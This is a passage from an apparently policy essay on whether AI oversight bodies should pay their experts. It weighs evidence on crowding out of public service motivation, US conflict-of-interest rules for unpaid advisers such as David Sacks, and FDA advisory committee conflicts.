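The second premise makes the case against pay look stronger than it is. Suppose an engineer could earn $250,000 elsewhere and would give up $60,000 a year to do safety testing. She accepts a public salary of $200,000, because $200,000 + $60,000 is more than $250,000. Now suppose that a year of service raises her motivation by $10,000 and receiving a salary lowers it by $30,000. Crowding out reduces her *m* to $40,000 despite the gain from service, and she leaves because $200,000 + $40,000 is less than $250,000.

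Without the salary, her motivation would have risen to $70,000, still far below her outside option, so she would never have taken the job. A $10,000 raise would keep her if it did not further reduce her motivation. Crowding out can therefore be a reason to pay more for full-time work. The case for withholding pay is stronger for a part-time seat whose holder keeps her regular income, since she gives up little by serving and a modest fee might change how she sees the role.

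The example measures motivation only by whether she stays. She might stay but work less carefully, so pay could do real harm even if nobody resigned. But less generosity does not always mean less service. Boston Review's *Giving Economists Their Due*, a reply to Sandel, argues that payment can increase supply even where it drives out moral motives completely, and cites a Swiss trial in which lottery tickets raised attendance at blood drives. An oversight body does not need its staff to have pure motives if their testing is competent and honest. It cannot easily check for honesty, though, so motives matter more to it than to a blood bank, which can test the blood it collects.

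Titmuss's explanation of why payment does harm also applies poorly to AI oversight. Arrow had asked why a market in blood should make anyone less willing to give. Singer answered that in Britain money could not buy blood, so donors knew that a patient depended on the goodwill of strangers. Once patients can buy blood, that reason to give is weaker. But developers and governments already buy AI expertise, so an expert who joins an unpaid panel cannot think she is giving something that money can't buy. Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition* argues more generally, against Sandel, that crowding out is a reason to keep some part of life free of payment, where people can exercise civic virtue, but does not show which part. Jury service or volunteering might serve that purpose as well as a seat on a technical panel.

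The third premise, that the changes last, receives the least attention. If service raised motivation for only a few months, former office holders would soon be no more public-spirited than before, and rotation would need another justification. Damage from payment can also fade. Healy writes in *Last Best Gifts* that Titmuss's book prompted the United States to reorganise its blood supply around voluntary donors, so paying for blood had not destroyed the country's capacity for giving it. The later donors may have been different people, however, which makes this better evidence about populations than about individuals.

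### Practice in a technical post

The comparison with a muscle holds only if someone performs the same kind of act many times. Blood donors do, and so did the citizens of Athens, who filled many public offices in turn. Most people can give blood or sit in an assembly, but few can tell whether a frontier model would help an amateur make a pathogen.

Wide rotation is hard when recruits are scarce. The EU AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026. If each served a single two-year term, the office, which already has trouble recruiting, would have to find 18 new evaluators a year to keep the unit the same size. Rotation on this scale might bring in more public-spirited people, but it would also bring in less experienced ones.

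Testing work may also give public spirit little exercise. A tester spends most of her day writing code, running models and checking results. She practises public spirit mainly when public and private interests diverge, for example when a developer presses her to soften a finding or a former colleague offers her a job. That might happen only twice in a quiet year. Routine work could still strengthen her commitment if she sees that it protects people, but so could careful work at a developer or a university.

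A full-time tester who stays for five years will meet more of these situations than a panel member who attends a few meetings, and far more than a director who leaves within days. So if public service motivation does grow through use, that is a reason to give technical staff long, full-time appointments, nearly all of which need a salary. The tester's response also matters. She gets practice in refusing to soften findings if her managers back her when she does so, but she may learn to stop objecting if they overrule her each time.

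Seats for lay members suit the older argument better, because many people could hold them. A board that rotated these seats every year or two could give hundreds of people some experience of governing AI over a few decades. The argument from habit would not require the seats to be unpaid.

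## What studies show about motivation in office and about paying for service

The argument from habit predicts that people who do public service become more willing to do it. Comparing long-serving officials with new recruits is a poor test, because officials who lost interest may have left. Suppose a testing institute employs ten people. Five would give up to $100,000 a year in pay to do the work and five would give up to $20,000, so the average is $60,000. If three of the less motivated resign, the average among the remaining seven rises to about $77,000, although nobody's motivation has changed. If developers hire three of the more motivated instead, the average falls to about $43,000.

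Researchers address this by questioning the same people more than once, but they still lose those who leave or stop replying. In *Why do they serve?*, Vincent and Glad (2016) received answers from more than 600 Danish soldiers, of whom 444 replied both before and after a mission. Bednarczuk notes in *Public Service Motivation and Attrition* that few researchers have tracked actual resignations. Most of the evidence on how service changes people therefore comes from those who stayed, or at least kept answering.

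### Motivation after starting a public job

*Public Service Motivation and Employment Sector* (Kjeldsen and Jacobsen, 2013) surveyed Danish physiotherapy students before they started work and again in their first jobs. Danish physiotherapists work in the public and private sectors in almost equal numbers and do similar work in both, which makes the sectors unusually easy to compare. The students' public service motivation fell sharply once they had jobs, but it fell less among those who joined public organisations. Motivation had not predicted which sector they wanted or which they entered, so the difference seems to have arisen after they started work.

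At best, public employment slowed a decline in motivation. Kjeldsen and Jacobsen attribute the decline to the shock of starting work, but they had no comparison group of graduates who stayed out of work. Some of the decline may have occurred because idealism fades after university, whether or not graduates start work.

A single score can also hide changes in opposite directions. Researchers usually measure public service motivation by asking people how far they agree with statements about four things: interest in policy making, commitment to the public interest, compassion and self-sacrifice. Kjeldsen (2012), in *Dynamics of Public Service Motivation*, followed Danish social workers into their first jobs and found that compassion fell substantially, commitment to the public interest hardly changed, and interest in policy making rose. In interviews, some of the social workers said they had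 come to suspect clients of exaggerating their illnesses. They also faced new computer systems and tight budgets. But several found that they could improve services from the inside, and one who as a student had cared only about close work with clients was now looking for chances to join improvement projects.

AI testers rarely meet the people they protect, so demanding clients are unlikely to wear them down. Their interest in policy could more plausibly grow, because they also learn from the inside which rules work.

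The closest parallel to AI oversight is *Reality Shock and Public Service Motivation*, a study of all 15 veterinary inspectors who joined the Dutch food safety authority in 2012. Interviewers spoke to them as their training began and again about 15 months later, when they were inspecting alone. Like evaluators who join a government institute from industry, they were qualified professionals, and all but one were new to the public sector. They also faced resistance from the businesses they inspected. Slaughterhouse workers could be aggressive, and shifts often began at four in the morning.

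At the first interview, 13 of the 15 recruits said that protecting animal welfare or public health motivated them. Motivation later declined, though not in everyone. The decline was associated with unclear expectations of the job and with differences in how individuals coped with difficulty. A study of 15 recruits to one agency cannot establish how common such declines are elsewhere. Still, it takes little effort for an oversight body to tell candidates plainly what the work involves.

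Longer studies find less change in motivation. Vogel and Kroll (2015), in *The Stability and Change of PSM-related Values across Time*, used a German household survey to follow 348 public employees from 1992 to 2008. In four surveys, the employees rated their interest in politics, the importance of being there for others, and the importance of political and social involvement, each on a four-point scale. Between 32% and 48% gave the same answer every time, depending on the item. Among those whose answers changed by a total of two points, at least nine in ten had moved one point and then returned to their original answer.

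Vogel and Kroll also found that political interest rose by 0.027 points with each year of age and fell by 0.021 points with each year at the same employer. Someone who stays with one employer for ten years would therefore gain only about 0.06 points. Care for others was not reliably linked to age or tenure. The fall with tenure goes against the argument from habit, but the estimate is fragile. Age and tenure rise together for anyone who stays with one employer, so separating their effects depends on people who changed employers. The analysis also cannot distinguish the effect of growing older from that of living through the same 16 years of German politics.

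There are other reasons not to treat these results as proof that motivation is fixed. A four-point scale misses small changes, and the sample includes only people who worked in the civil service at all four surveys. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two long-running German surveys and found that people's values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly. *Exploring the foundational origins of public service motivation* compared 1,035 pairs of twins and traced differences in motivation to individual experience, with no important role for genes. But twin studies count measurement error as individual experience, and that experience includes much besides a person's job.

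*Reality Shock and Public Service Motivation* also reviews earlier work, which has produced mixed results. One group of researchers found that motivation rose when people entered the public sector and stayed higher for at least five years. Another found that it dipped and then recovered within the first year. A 2017 meta-analysis found no significant relationship between motivation and length of service, as one would expect if jobs that raise motivation are about as common as jobs that lower it. An oversight body would therefore be unwise to hire indifferent people and rely on the work to motivate them.

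### Service for a limited time

Evidence on salaried careers is only part of the matter, because the case for rotation rests on short service having a lasting effect. Deployment to war is the most intense example of short service. Brænder and Andersen (2013), in *Does Deployment to War Affect Public Service Motivation?*, surveyed two companies of soldiers before and after a tour of Afghanistan in 2011. Compassion fell, commitment to the public interest rose, and willingness to sacrifice oneself did not change systematically. Lyk-Jensen, Heidemann and Glad (2012), in *Soldiers*, found that Danish troops' reasons for serving were largely about doing good for others before deployment, but had more to do with income and personal development afterwards. The effects of combat are not a sound basis for setting panel terms, but these studies show that a short period of service can change motives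 in either direction.

AmeriCorps, an American national service programme, provides better evidence for rotation. Full-time members typically work 1,700 hours over about a year in a school, charity or public agency, and receive a modest living allowance and money towards education. The Corporation for National and Community Service's *Still Serving* (2008) compares 2,192 members who enrolled in 1999–2000 with 1,925 people who had asked about the programme or applied but did not join. The researchers matched members with similar non-members and compared how the two groups' attitudes changed.

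The table gives effect sizes, in standard deviations, for the larger of two AmeriCorps branches. An effect of 0.51 would put the average member above roughly 70% of the comparison group, and an effect of 0.24 above about 59%.

| Attitude | Effect reported in 2004 | Effect in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to the community | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Understanding of local problems | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Importance of taking part in the neighbourhood | 0.27 | 0.03 |
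| Importance of civic duties such as voting | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Confidence in working with local government | 0.21 | 0.28 |

Two of the five effects had almost vanished by 2007 and one had halved. The effects that lasted best were on knowing about local problems and being able to get something done about them, which may be closer to competence than to motivation. Ward (2014), in *Cultivating Public Service Motivation through AmeriCorps Service*, analysed the same data with measures closer to public service motivation. He found gains in commitment to the public interest and in civic awareness just after the programme, and many of these were still present seven years later. The comparison group's scores fell over the period, so part of the measured benefit may be a decline that members avoided.

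These are the strongest results in favour of habit, but they have two main weaknesses. People who enquired and joined probably differ from those who enquired and did not, in ways that matching cannot fully remove, and only 58% of the original respondents answered the last survey. The agency that runs AmeriCorps co-wrote the 2008 report and had an interest in favourable results, although an outside research firm worked on it and the report includes the effects that faded.

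American juries offer a cleaner comparison, because courts choose jurors largely by lot and jurors have little control over whether their case reaches deliberation. In *Jury Service and Electoral Participation* (2008), John Gastil and colleagues matched court records for more than 13,000 jurors with their voting records, which are more reliable than questionnaires because people may exaggerate how often they vote. People who had seldom voted before became somewhat more likely to vote after deliberating in a criminal trial. Regular voters did not change, since they had little room to improve, and civil trials had no clear effect. But voting takes only an hour or so, so these results do not show that jury service makes people more willing to accept a demanding office.

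Jurors and AmeriCorps members both usually receive small payments, a fact that advocates of unpaid service tend to overlook. The payments may have affected their motives, but they did not prevent the gains that Ward and Gastil found. The studies cannot show whether the gains would have been larger without the payments.

An unpaid panel also gives its members much less practice than AmeriCorps does. Someone who serves ten eight-hour days a year for three years puts in 240 hours, about a seventh of an AmeriCorps year. She is probably also older and already has settled views about public life. Serving on the panel could still change her, but these studies give little reason to expect it.

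### Experiments on payment

The best-known evidence that payment drives out public spirit comes from Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a candidate site for a nuclear waste repository. In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee report a 1993 survey of 305 residents. When asked whether they would accept the repository, 50.8% said yes. When then asked whether they would accept it if each resident received between $2,175 and $6,525 a year, only 24.6% said yes. The size of the offer made no significant difference, and when the interviewers raised it, only one person who had refused changed their answer.

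The sums were substantial, so small offers do not explain the result. But the residents were answering a hypothetical question, and the money was for accepting a hazard. Such an offer can look like a bribe, and it can suggest that the hazard is worse than people thought, although Frey and Oberholzer-Gee found little evidence of the second effect. A wage for testing AI models suggests neither bribery nor danger, at least to a candidate who expects to be paid for work.

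Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied effort instead of consent in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000). In one experiment, 160 Israeli students answered 50 questions from an intelligence test. In another, 90 pairs of schoolchildren collected for charity door to door, and the researchers paid some of them a commission separately from the donations.

| Task | No reward for results | Very small reward | Larger reward |
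|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 50 | 28.4 | 23.1 (0.1 shekel per answer) | 34.7 (1 shekel), 34.1 (3 shekels) |
| Shekels collected per pair | 239 | 154 (1% commission) | 219 (10% commission) |

A very small reward produced worse results than no reward in both experiments. The larger reward produced better results than no reward only on the students' test, so the advice in the paper's title fits the students better than the schoolchildren. Every student in that first experiment, including those in the "no reward" group, received 60 shekels for turning up, a detail that people who cite the paper against modest fees tend to leave out. The group that did well without a reward for results was in effect on a flat wage. The test results are therefore evidence against tiny bonuses on top of pay, but provide little evidence about whether to pay people at all.

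Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson studied Titmuss's own subject in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008). They invited 262 Swedish students to take the health examination needed to become a blood donor. They offered some students no money, some 50 kronor (about $7), and some a choice between keeping the 50 kronor and giving it to charity. Among women, 52% agreed when offered no money, 30% when offered payment, and 53% when they could give the money to charity. Payment had no significant effect on men or on the sample as a whole. Because the effect appeared only among women in a small sample, it needs replicating before anyone bases policy on it, though the higher share under the charity option suggests that the women minded how the payment made them look, to themselves or to others.

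Results from actual blood drives mostly show the opposite. *Will There Be Blood?* (2012), by Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim, examined nearly 14,000 American Red Cross drives. Drives that offered gifts such as T-shirts or coupons collected roughly 15 to 20% more blood, and more valuable gifts had larger effects. The Red Cross did not have to turn away a larger share of donors as ineligible. However, a substantial part of the gain came from people who would otherwise have given at a neighbouring drive. *Rewarding Volunteers* (2014), by the same economists, reports a randomised trial of gift cards worth $5, $10 and $15. The cards increased donations, more so at higher values, and had no long-term effect after the offer ended. If they had reduced donors' goodwill, donations should have fallen below their earlier level.

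The form of the payment may explain part of the disagreement. In *Do All Material Incentives for Pro-Social Activities Backfire?* (2010), Lacetera and Macis report a survey of blood donors in an Italian town. A substantial share said they would stop giving if they received €10 in cash, but donors did not object in the same way to a voucher of equal value. These were stated intentions, which are weaker evidence than behavior. A systematic review by Claudia Niza and colleagues (2013) pooled several studies and found no reliable effect of financial incentives on donation, positive or negative, so the Red Cross results do not settle the question either.

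Payment also seems to motivate people less when others can see it. In *Doing Good or Doing Well?* (2009), Dan Ariely and colleagues had students perform a dull task to earn money for charity. Paying the students as well raised effort among those who worked in private, but not among those whose effort others would learn about. They argue that a public reward makes the work look less generous. If so, a fee is more likely to put off a prominent member of a public panel than an unknown tester on a government payroll.

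In 1999, Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments on whether rewards reduce interest in a task. Tangible rewards that people expected, and received for doing or completing a task, reduced the time they later spent on it by choice. Rewards that did not depend on doing the task had no such effect. Other psychologists disputed how general the harm was, and most of the experiments used puzzles and games with children or students. The distinction between rewards that depend on the task and those that don't is still useful, because a salary is less closely tied to any one piece of work than a bonus is.

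### Token fees for experts

No experiment has compared a fee, a salary and no pay among senior technical experts, so any advice about oversight bodies is an inference from studies of people in quite different circumstances. A blood donor gives up an hour and might receive $7, and most donors have no going rate for their blood to compare that with. An AI engineer who could earn $1 million a year makes about $4,000 per working day. She might find a daily fee of $400 insulting because it is a tenth of her usual rate. But she also sells her expertise every day, so being paid for it may seem normal to her.

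The acceptance condition, in which *m* is the money value of a candidate's motivation, helps show when a fee is worth offering. If an engineer would lose no income by joining a panel that meets ten days a year, and her *m* for the seat is $3,000, she would serve unpaid. A fee of $400 a day would add $4,000, making the seat more attractive to her unless it reduced *m* by more than $4,000. But because she would have accepted anyway, the fee doesn't help the body recruit her and could reduce her motivation.

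A researcher on short-term grants might lose $400 for each day she attends. If her *m* is also $3,000, she declines the unpaid seat, because it would cost her $4,000 a year. With the fee, she can accept even if payment destroys all of her motivation, though the panel would then have reason to worry about how carefully she read the papers. The fee can therefore determine whether she serves, even if it is pointless for the first woman.

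On this evidence, the least promising policy is a small flat fee presented as the price of an expert's time. It is too low to attract anyone who could earn a lot elsewhere, and it is the kind of payment most likely to do harm, if any does. For part-time seats, a body could instead refund lost earnings on request, up to a limit, and describe the money as a refund. Members could decline it or direct it to charity, as the students in Mellström and Johannesson's study could. This proposal relies on a guess about how experts would interpret the payment, based partly on a subgroup of Swedish students. It would be cheap to try, because the body would pay little to experts who lose no income.

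Full-time posts need a salary anyway, so for them the crowding-out experiments are more useful for deciding how to structure pay than whether to offer it. The UK AI Security Institute's technical allowance is a fixed sum, so it resembles the rewards that did not harm motivation in the psychologists' experiments. A small bonus for each completed evaluation would resemble the tenth of a shekel per correct answer in Gneezy and Rustichini's experiment, and would also reward testers for finishing quickly.

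An oversight body's panel is probably too small for it to test the effect of a fee by offering one to a random half of the people it invites. The EU's scientific panel has 60 seats, and Mellström and Johannesson could not get a clear overall answer from 262 students.

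## Unpaid office holders and their outside income

An office holder whom the public does not pay has to live on something else. She may have her own wealth, another employer may keep her on its payroll, or a sponsor such as a charity may pay her to serve. The experiments on payment are of little help here, because a blood donor does not need an income from giving blood.

Each source of outside income makes an unpaid office holder depend on different people. Cash or government bonds leave her fairly independent, but the value of shares in frontier developers rises and falls with the decisions she advises on. If she owns $10 million of such shares and blocks a rule that would cut their value by 2%, she avoids a $200,000 loss, which is more than a year's salary in most government posts.

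An employer can subtly influence a fellow on leave without ever telling her what to write, because she knows it decides her bonus and whether her job will still exist when she returns. A sponsor usually has no product to sell, but it chooses whom to fund and whether to renew the funding, so a fellow may avoid conclusions that would disappoint it.

A salaried official also depends on whoever pays her, and a government can have bad reasons for wanting a lenient report. But she is at least supposed to serve the government, and she has no second employer whose interests she must weigh against the government's.

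### Dollar-a-year men

During the First World War the US government wanted industrialists to help it organise production. The law generally barred agencies from accepting free labour, so agencies paid these men a dollar a year while their companies kept paying their salaries. The practice returned in the Second World War, when hundreds of executives moved to Washington to work in agencies that planned war production.

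A Senate committee led by Harry Truman, the future president, attacked the arrangement in January 1942. It worried mainly that even honest men would see problems from their own industry's point of view. A man on a steelmaker's payroll, for example, could sincerely conclude that the country had enough steel mills, at a time when his employer feared owning idle ones after the war. Donald Nelson, whom Roosevelt had just put in charge of war production, replied that he needed men who understood industry from the inside, and that many of them could not meet their mortgages and other commitments on a government salary. The committee disliked this answer but let Nelson keep the arrangement.

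Nelson had a recruitment problem much like that of a testing institute today. Paying market salaries would have solved it, but a production planner would then have earned far more than a cabinet secretary. Letting the companies pay the salaries was cheaper for the Treasury and politically easier.

The practice returned during the Korean War, when the Defense Production Act of 1950 let agencies appoint businessmen "without compensation". In 1955 a House subcommittee under Emanuel Celler held hearings on these appointees, especially those in the Commerce Department, where executives still on company payrolls ran divisions that dealt with their own industries, often for about six months each. Congress tightened the Act that year. On policy matters, unpaid appointees could now only advise full-time salaried officials. The government also had to publish their employers' names and their financial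 interests.

Seven years later Congress rewrote the general conflict-of-interest laws, partly because of the opposite complaint, that they treated a consultant who came in for a few days a year much like a career official. Roswell Perkins, a lawyer who took part in the reform, recalled that qualified people had repeatedly turned down seats on advisory committees as a result. *Counting Days of Service for Special Government Employees* (Cusick, 2007) quotes Perkins and also Attorney General Robert Kennedy, who said that recruiting temporary experts was one of the law's main purposes. The October 1962 statute therefore created the category of special government employee, with looser rules.

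### The American rules for temporary officials

Before appointing someone as a special government employee, an agency must estimate in good faith that the person will work no more than 130 days over the coming year. Cusick, then head of the Office of Government Ethics, which interprets federal ethics rules, explains that the appointee keeps this status for the whole year even if she works more than 130 days. After that year, the agency must make a new estimate that takes the previous year into account.

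Part of a day of service normally counts as a whole day, and so does any weekend day on which the person works. A Justice Department opinion, summarised in the Office of Government Ethics' *Days of Service by Special Government Employees* (2007), reaffirmed this rule for the further restrictions that begin after 60 days of service. Cusick allows some exceptions. Any day for which the government pays must count, but an unpaid adviser need not count a day on which she only filled in forms, sent a short email or read an article for a quarter of an hour. If she exchanges many messages in a day, she should count it. The system relies on advisers to count honestly, and unpaid advisers have more discretion than paid ones.

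The most important restriction is section 208 of Title 18, the federal criminal code, which applies to temporary and unpaid officials as well as permanent ones. An official commits a crime if she takes a substantial part in a "particular matter" that she knows will affect her own financial interests or those of her spouse, minor children, business partners or outside employer. A particular matter can be a contract with one company or a rule for one industry, such as export controls on AI chips, but not something as broad as a general tax reform. An adviser who works for a chipmaker may therefore help design the tax reform but must stay out of the export controls, unless an exemption or a waiver covers her.

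A waiver is advance permission to act despite the interest. The official responsible for the appointment can grant one if, in that official's judgement, the interest is too small to affect the integrity of the adviser's work. The official can also grant one to a special government employee on an advisory committee if the need for that person's services outweighs the potential conflict. The Office of Government Ethics gives its view but cannot veto a waiver. For people whom the president appoints to boards and committees, the White House counsel, a lawyer who works for the president, decides whether to grant a waiver, according to the notes in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

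Section 209 makes it a crime for a private party to pay a federal official for government work, and for the official to take the money. However, it exempts special government employees and anyone who serves without compensation. Suppose an engineer earns $1 million a year from a frontier developer, and a federal agency with the power to take unpaid staff wants her full-time. If she accepts a government salary of $150,000, the developer may not supplement it. If she declines the salary, the developer may keep paying her the full $1 million while she works for the government. Section 208 would still bar her from matters affecting the company unless she had a waiver.

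Giving up a salary can also keep an adviser's finances out of view. Special government employees must publish their financial disclosures only if they are paid above a certain level and work more than 60 days (Rogelberg, 2025, *White House confirms Elon Musk is a 'special government employee'*). Others generally report in confidence to their agency. Because Elon Musk's role was unpaid, he did not have to publish his holdings, even though he ran a government cost-cutting drive while his companies held federal contracts. The rules of 1955 had required more openness from unpaid businessmen, because Congress saw their lack of a government salary as a reason to ask who was paying them.

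### David Sacks at the White House

David Sacks, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026. He took no salary and remained a partner at Craft. In May 2025, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the Office of Government Ethics about the arrangement, citing press reports that the White House had scaled back the job because Sacks did not want to give up Craft or go through Senate confirmation. Sacks had announced that he would spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley.

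*U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) reports that he and Craft disposed of more than $200 million in crypto holdings, of which at least $85 million was his own. In June 2025 Axios (2025) reported, citing a White House memo, that he was also selling his stakes in large AI companies, including xAI and Meta. These sales were more expensive for him because special government employees, unlike permanent officials, cannot postpone the capital gains tax on assets they sell to comply with ethics rules.

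The White House gave him two waivers for the rest. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes the first, dated 5 March 2025, in which the White House counsel waived "any conflict of interest" in general matters concerning the digital asset industry. *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) reports that the second followed in June and covered AI.

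The crypto waiver shows how the test of size works. According to Warren's letter, Sacks kept stakes in private crypto companies that came to less than 3.8% of his investments, and the White House accepted that his work could change their value but judged them too small to affect his integrity. For an investor with $1 billion, 3.8% would be $38 million, and a policy that raised the value of those stakes by 10% would earn him $3.8 million. A salaried official with $100,000 in savings, all of it in one crypto company, would look far more compromised by this measure, although the same policy would earn her only $10,000. Using percentages makes some sense, because $3.8 million changes a billionaire's life less than $10,000 might change hers, but it allows the richest advisers to keep the largest stakes.

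In late 2025 the New York Times analysed Sacks's disclosures and counted 708 technology investments, of which at least 449 were in companies with ties to AI, according to an extract reproduced by AlterNet. Many of these ties may be slight, since many software companies now use AI. In Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), Kathleen Clark, a specialist in government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called his waivers "sham ethics waivers" that lacked objective analysis, and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, objects in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) that Sacks made policy instead of merely carrying it out. Its examples include the White House's AI Action Plan and a deal to sell advanced chips to the United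 Arab Emirates.

Sacks dismissed the newspaper's report as an "anti-truth" hit job, according to an AFP article carried by SpaceDaily. He argued on his podcast that serving had cost him a lot of money because he had sold promising investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts in Craft's investments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Marc Benioff of Salesforce defended him publicly.

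His point about cost deserves some weight, since selling fast-growing AI shares was a poor choice if he wanted only to get richer. But the investments he kept still create an incentive. His appeal to the ethics office is weaker. Warren's letter quotes the crypto waiver as leaving the final decision to the White House after consultation, and Warren could not tell whether the office had supported it. Trump had also dismissed the office's director about a month before the waiver.

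The other dispute was over how many days Sacks worked. A full-time employee works about 260 days a year before holidays, so the 130-day limit is half a working year. If Sacks spent half of every week on government business in Washington, he would have used all 130 days there and had none left for official work in California.

In September 2025, eight members of Congress wrote to Sacks about this in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2025). They calculated that he would have reached his 130th day on 25 July if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. Craft said that Sacks divided his weeks to stay under the limit, and the White House said that he counted only the days on which he did government work. Both accounts are consistent with Cusick's guidance, as long as Sacks did no more than send a few short messages on the days he left out. The lawmakers asked for a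 list of dates because no public record allowed anyone to check.

Proof that he had exceeded the limit would have changed less than the argument suggested. Under the rule Cusick describes, he would have kept his status and its exemptions until the end of the year, and Rogelberg found no explicit penalty for exceeding it. The main effect would have come in January 2026, when the White House had to make a new estimate and would have struggled to justify another 130 days.

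Sacks announced on 26 March 2026 that his time as a special government employee had ended, according to Reuters. He had started 14 months earlier. An administration official confirmed the departure to the Daily Signal, and *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that his 130 days had not been consecutive. The White House was inconsistent about his departure. According to *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* (Fox Business), a senior adviser said Sacks would keep his duties as AI and crypto czar.

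Sacks had meanwhile become co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, another unpaid post. He also continued to influence decisions. In May the president postponed an AI executive order at the last minute after Sacks raised the industry's concerns about it, *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* reported (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026).

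*Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) found in November that two senior Craft executives were directors of a group that campaigns against AI regulation. Craft replied that it was not a donor to the group or involved in it, and that its employees could sit on non-profit boards in a personal capacity. Sacks endorsed the group when it launched, but the link does not show that he directs it. The case shows how an adviser's firm can have connections to political campaigns as well as to the companies it invests in. A declaration that lists only shareholdings would miss the political connections.

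Senator Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury have proposed changing the law. According to *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (2025), from Warren's office, their bill would have required the Office of Government Ethics to agree to Sacks's waivers, made him recuse himself from more decisions, and opened his financial disclosure to the public. Requiring the ethics office's agreement looks the most useful of these changes, since it would take the final decision away from the people who wanted to appoint him, but it would help much less under a president willing to replace the head of that office.

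None of this shows that Sacks's investments changed his advice. Many investors with his political views would oppose AI regulation whatever they owned, and he would have found it hard to succeed as a technology investor without believing in technology companies. Steve Bannon, who lobbied against Sacks's policies, told NPR that he was bothered more by Sacks's judgement than by his conflicts of interest. Researchers cannot separate conviction from financial interest by studying one man's record. They would need to compare many advisers with different financial interests who answer the same questions.

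### Financial ties and votes at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provides such a comparison. Before deciding on a drug, it often asks a committee of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Most of these experts serve as special government employees, and many have worked for drug companies. The FDA used to publish the financial interests of experts who received conflict-of-interest waivers.

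In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members who had financial ties to the company behind the drug with members who had no ties to any affected company.

| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, relative to members with no ties | Chance of a favourable vote if a member with no ties has a 50% chance |
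|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 times | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 times (not statistically significant) | 54% |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 times | 83% |

The last column converts Pham-Kanter's odds into probabilities because readers can easily mistake a fivefold increase in the odds for a fivefold increase in the probability.

Members who worked only for the sponsor favoured it, especially if they sat on its advisory board. Members who also had ties to competitors showed no clear bias. Their interests may have roughly cancelled out, since approval of one company's drug can hurt its rivals. Another possible explanation is that a specialist whom every company wants to hire loses little by offending any one of them.

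Pham-Kanter did not assign the ties at random, so money may not be the cause of the voting pattern. A company tends to invite doctors who already admire its drug to join its advisory board, and they might have voted the same way without the invitation. An agency that wants a balanced committee should care about the bias in either case, but the remedy depends on the cause. Making members give up their ties will remove the bias if the money causes it, but if companies choose people who already agree with them, the agency has to find different members.

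Bias in individual votes does not always change the result. Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings of FDA drug committees between 2001 and 2004, and found that excluding every member with a conflict would not have reversed any majority. But in February 2005 a committee voted on painkillers that raised the risk of heart attacks, and the New York Times found that ten of the 32 voters had ties to the manufacturers. The committee voted 17 to 13 to keep Bextra on the market and 17 to 15 to let Vioxx return. Without those ten members, both votes would have gone the other way, by 12 to 8 and 14 to 8. Conflicts are therefore most dangerous on close questions, where a government also most needs advice.

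The evidence applies to AI with some adjustments. FDA advisers usually receive a modest fee for meeting days, so the study tests the effect of outside ties and cannot show whether withholding the fee would have made things worse. A committee of a dozen or more can also outvote a biased member, but a president's personal adviser has no voting colleagues.

The finding about ties to competitors concerns votes on one company's product and does not extend to rules for the whole industry. If the EU's scientific panel assesses a single developer's model, a member who consults for three rival developers may be less of a worry than one who consults only for the developer in question. But if the question is whether to regulate all developers more strictly, her ties no longer cancel out, because all her clients would prefer the same answer. Similarly, an investor with hundreds of AI holdings who advises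 on national policy has a good deal of reason to favour the industry, even though he has little reason to favour one company over another.

### When a charity or another employer pays

Fellowships can bring outside specialists into government without a company paying their salaries. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American non-profit, pays fellows with expertise in AI and other technologies to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. In 2023 Politico reported that its fellows, funded by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, were working at the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the State Department, and for congressional committees. Critics told Politico that the money gave a billionaire's charity influence over AI policy and drew attention to catastrophic risks at the expense of present harms. They also pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties with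 AI developers. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

Horizon said in its defence that it does not direct its fellows' work, and that the offices choose and supervise them. This reasonably answers the charge that a donor gives orders, but it doesn't address selection. A programme that interviews hundreds of applicants can fill government offices with people who share its outlook, even if it never contacts them again. The Truman committee had the same worry about honest executives. But fellows have a much weaker financial incentive than those executives did, since a fellow normally owns no part of the charity and makes no money for it by recommending a rule.

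Companies can fund fellowships too. In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society, placed six AI fellows in congressional offices with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. The society chose the fellows and pooled the money, so no fellow was paid by a single company. Pooling reduces the risk of favouritism towards one company but, as with the FDA adviser who has many clients, it helps much less when Congress is writing rules for all five.

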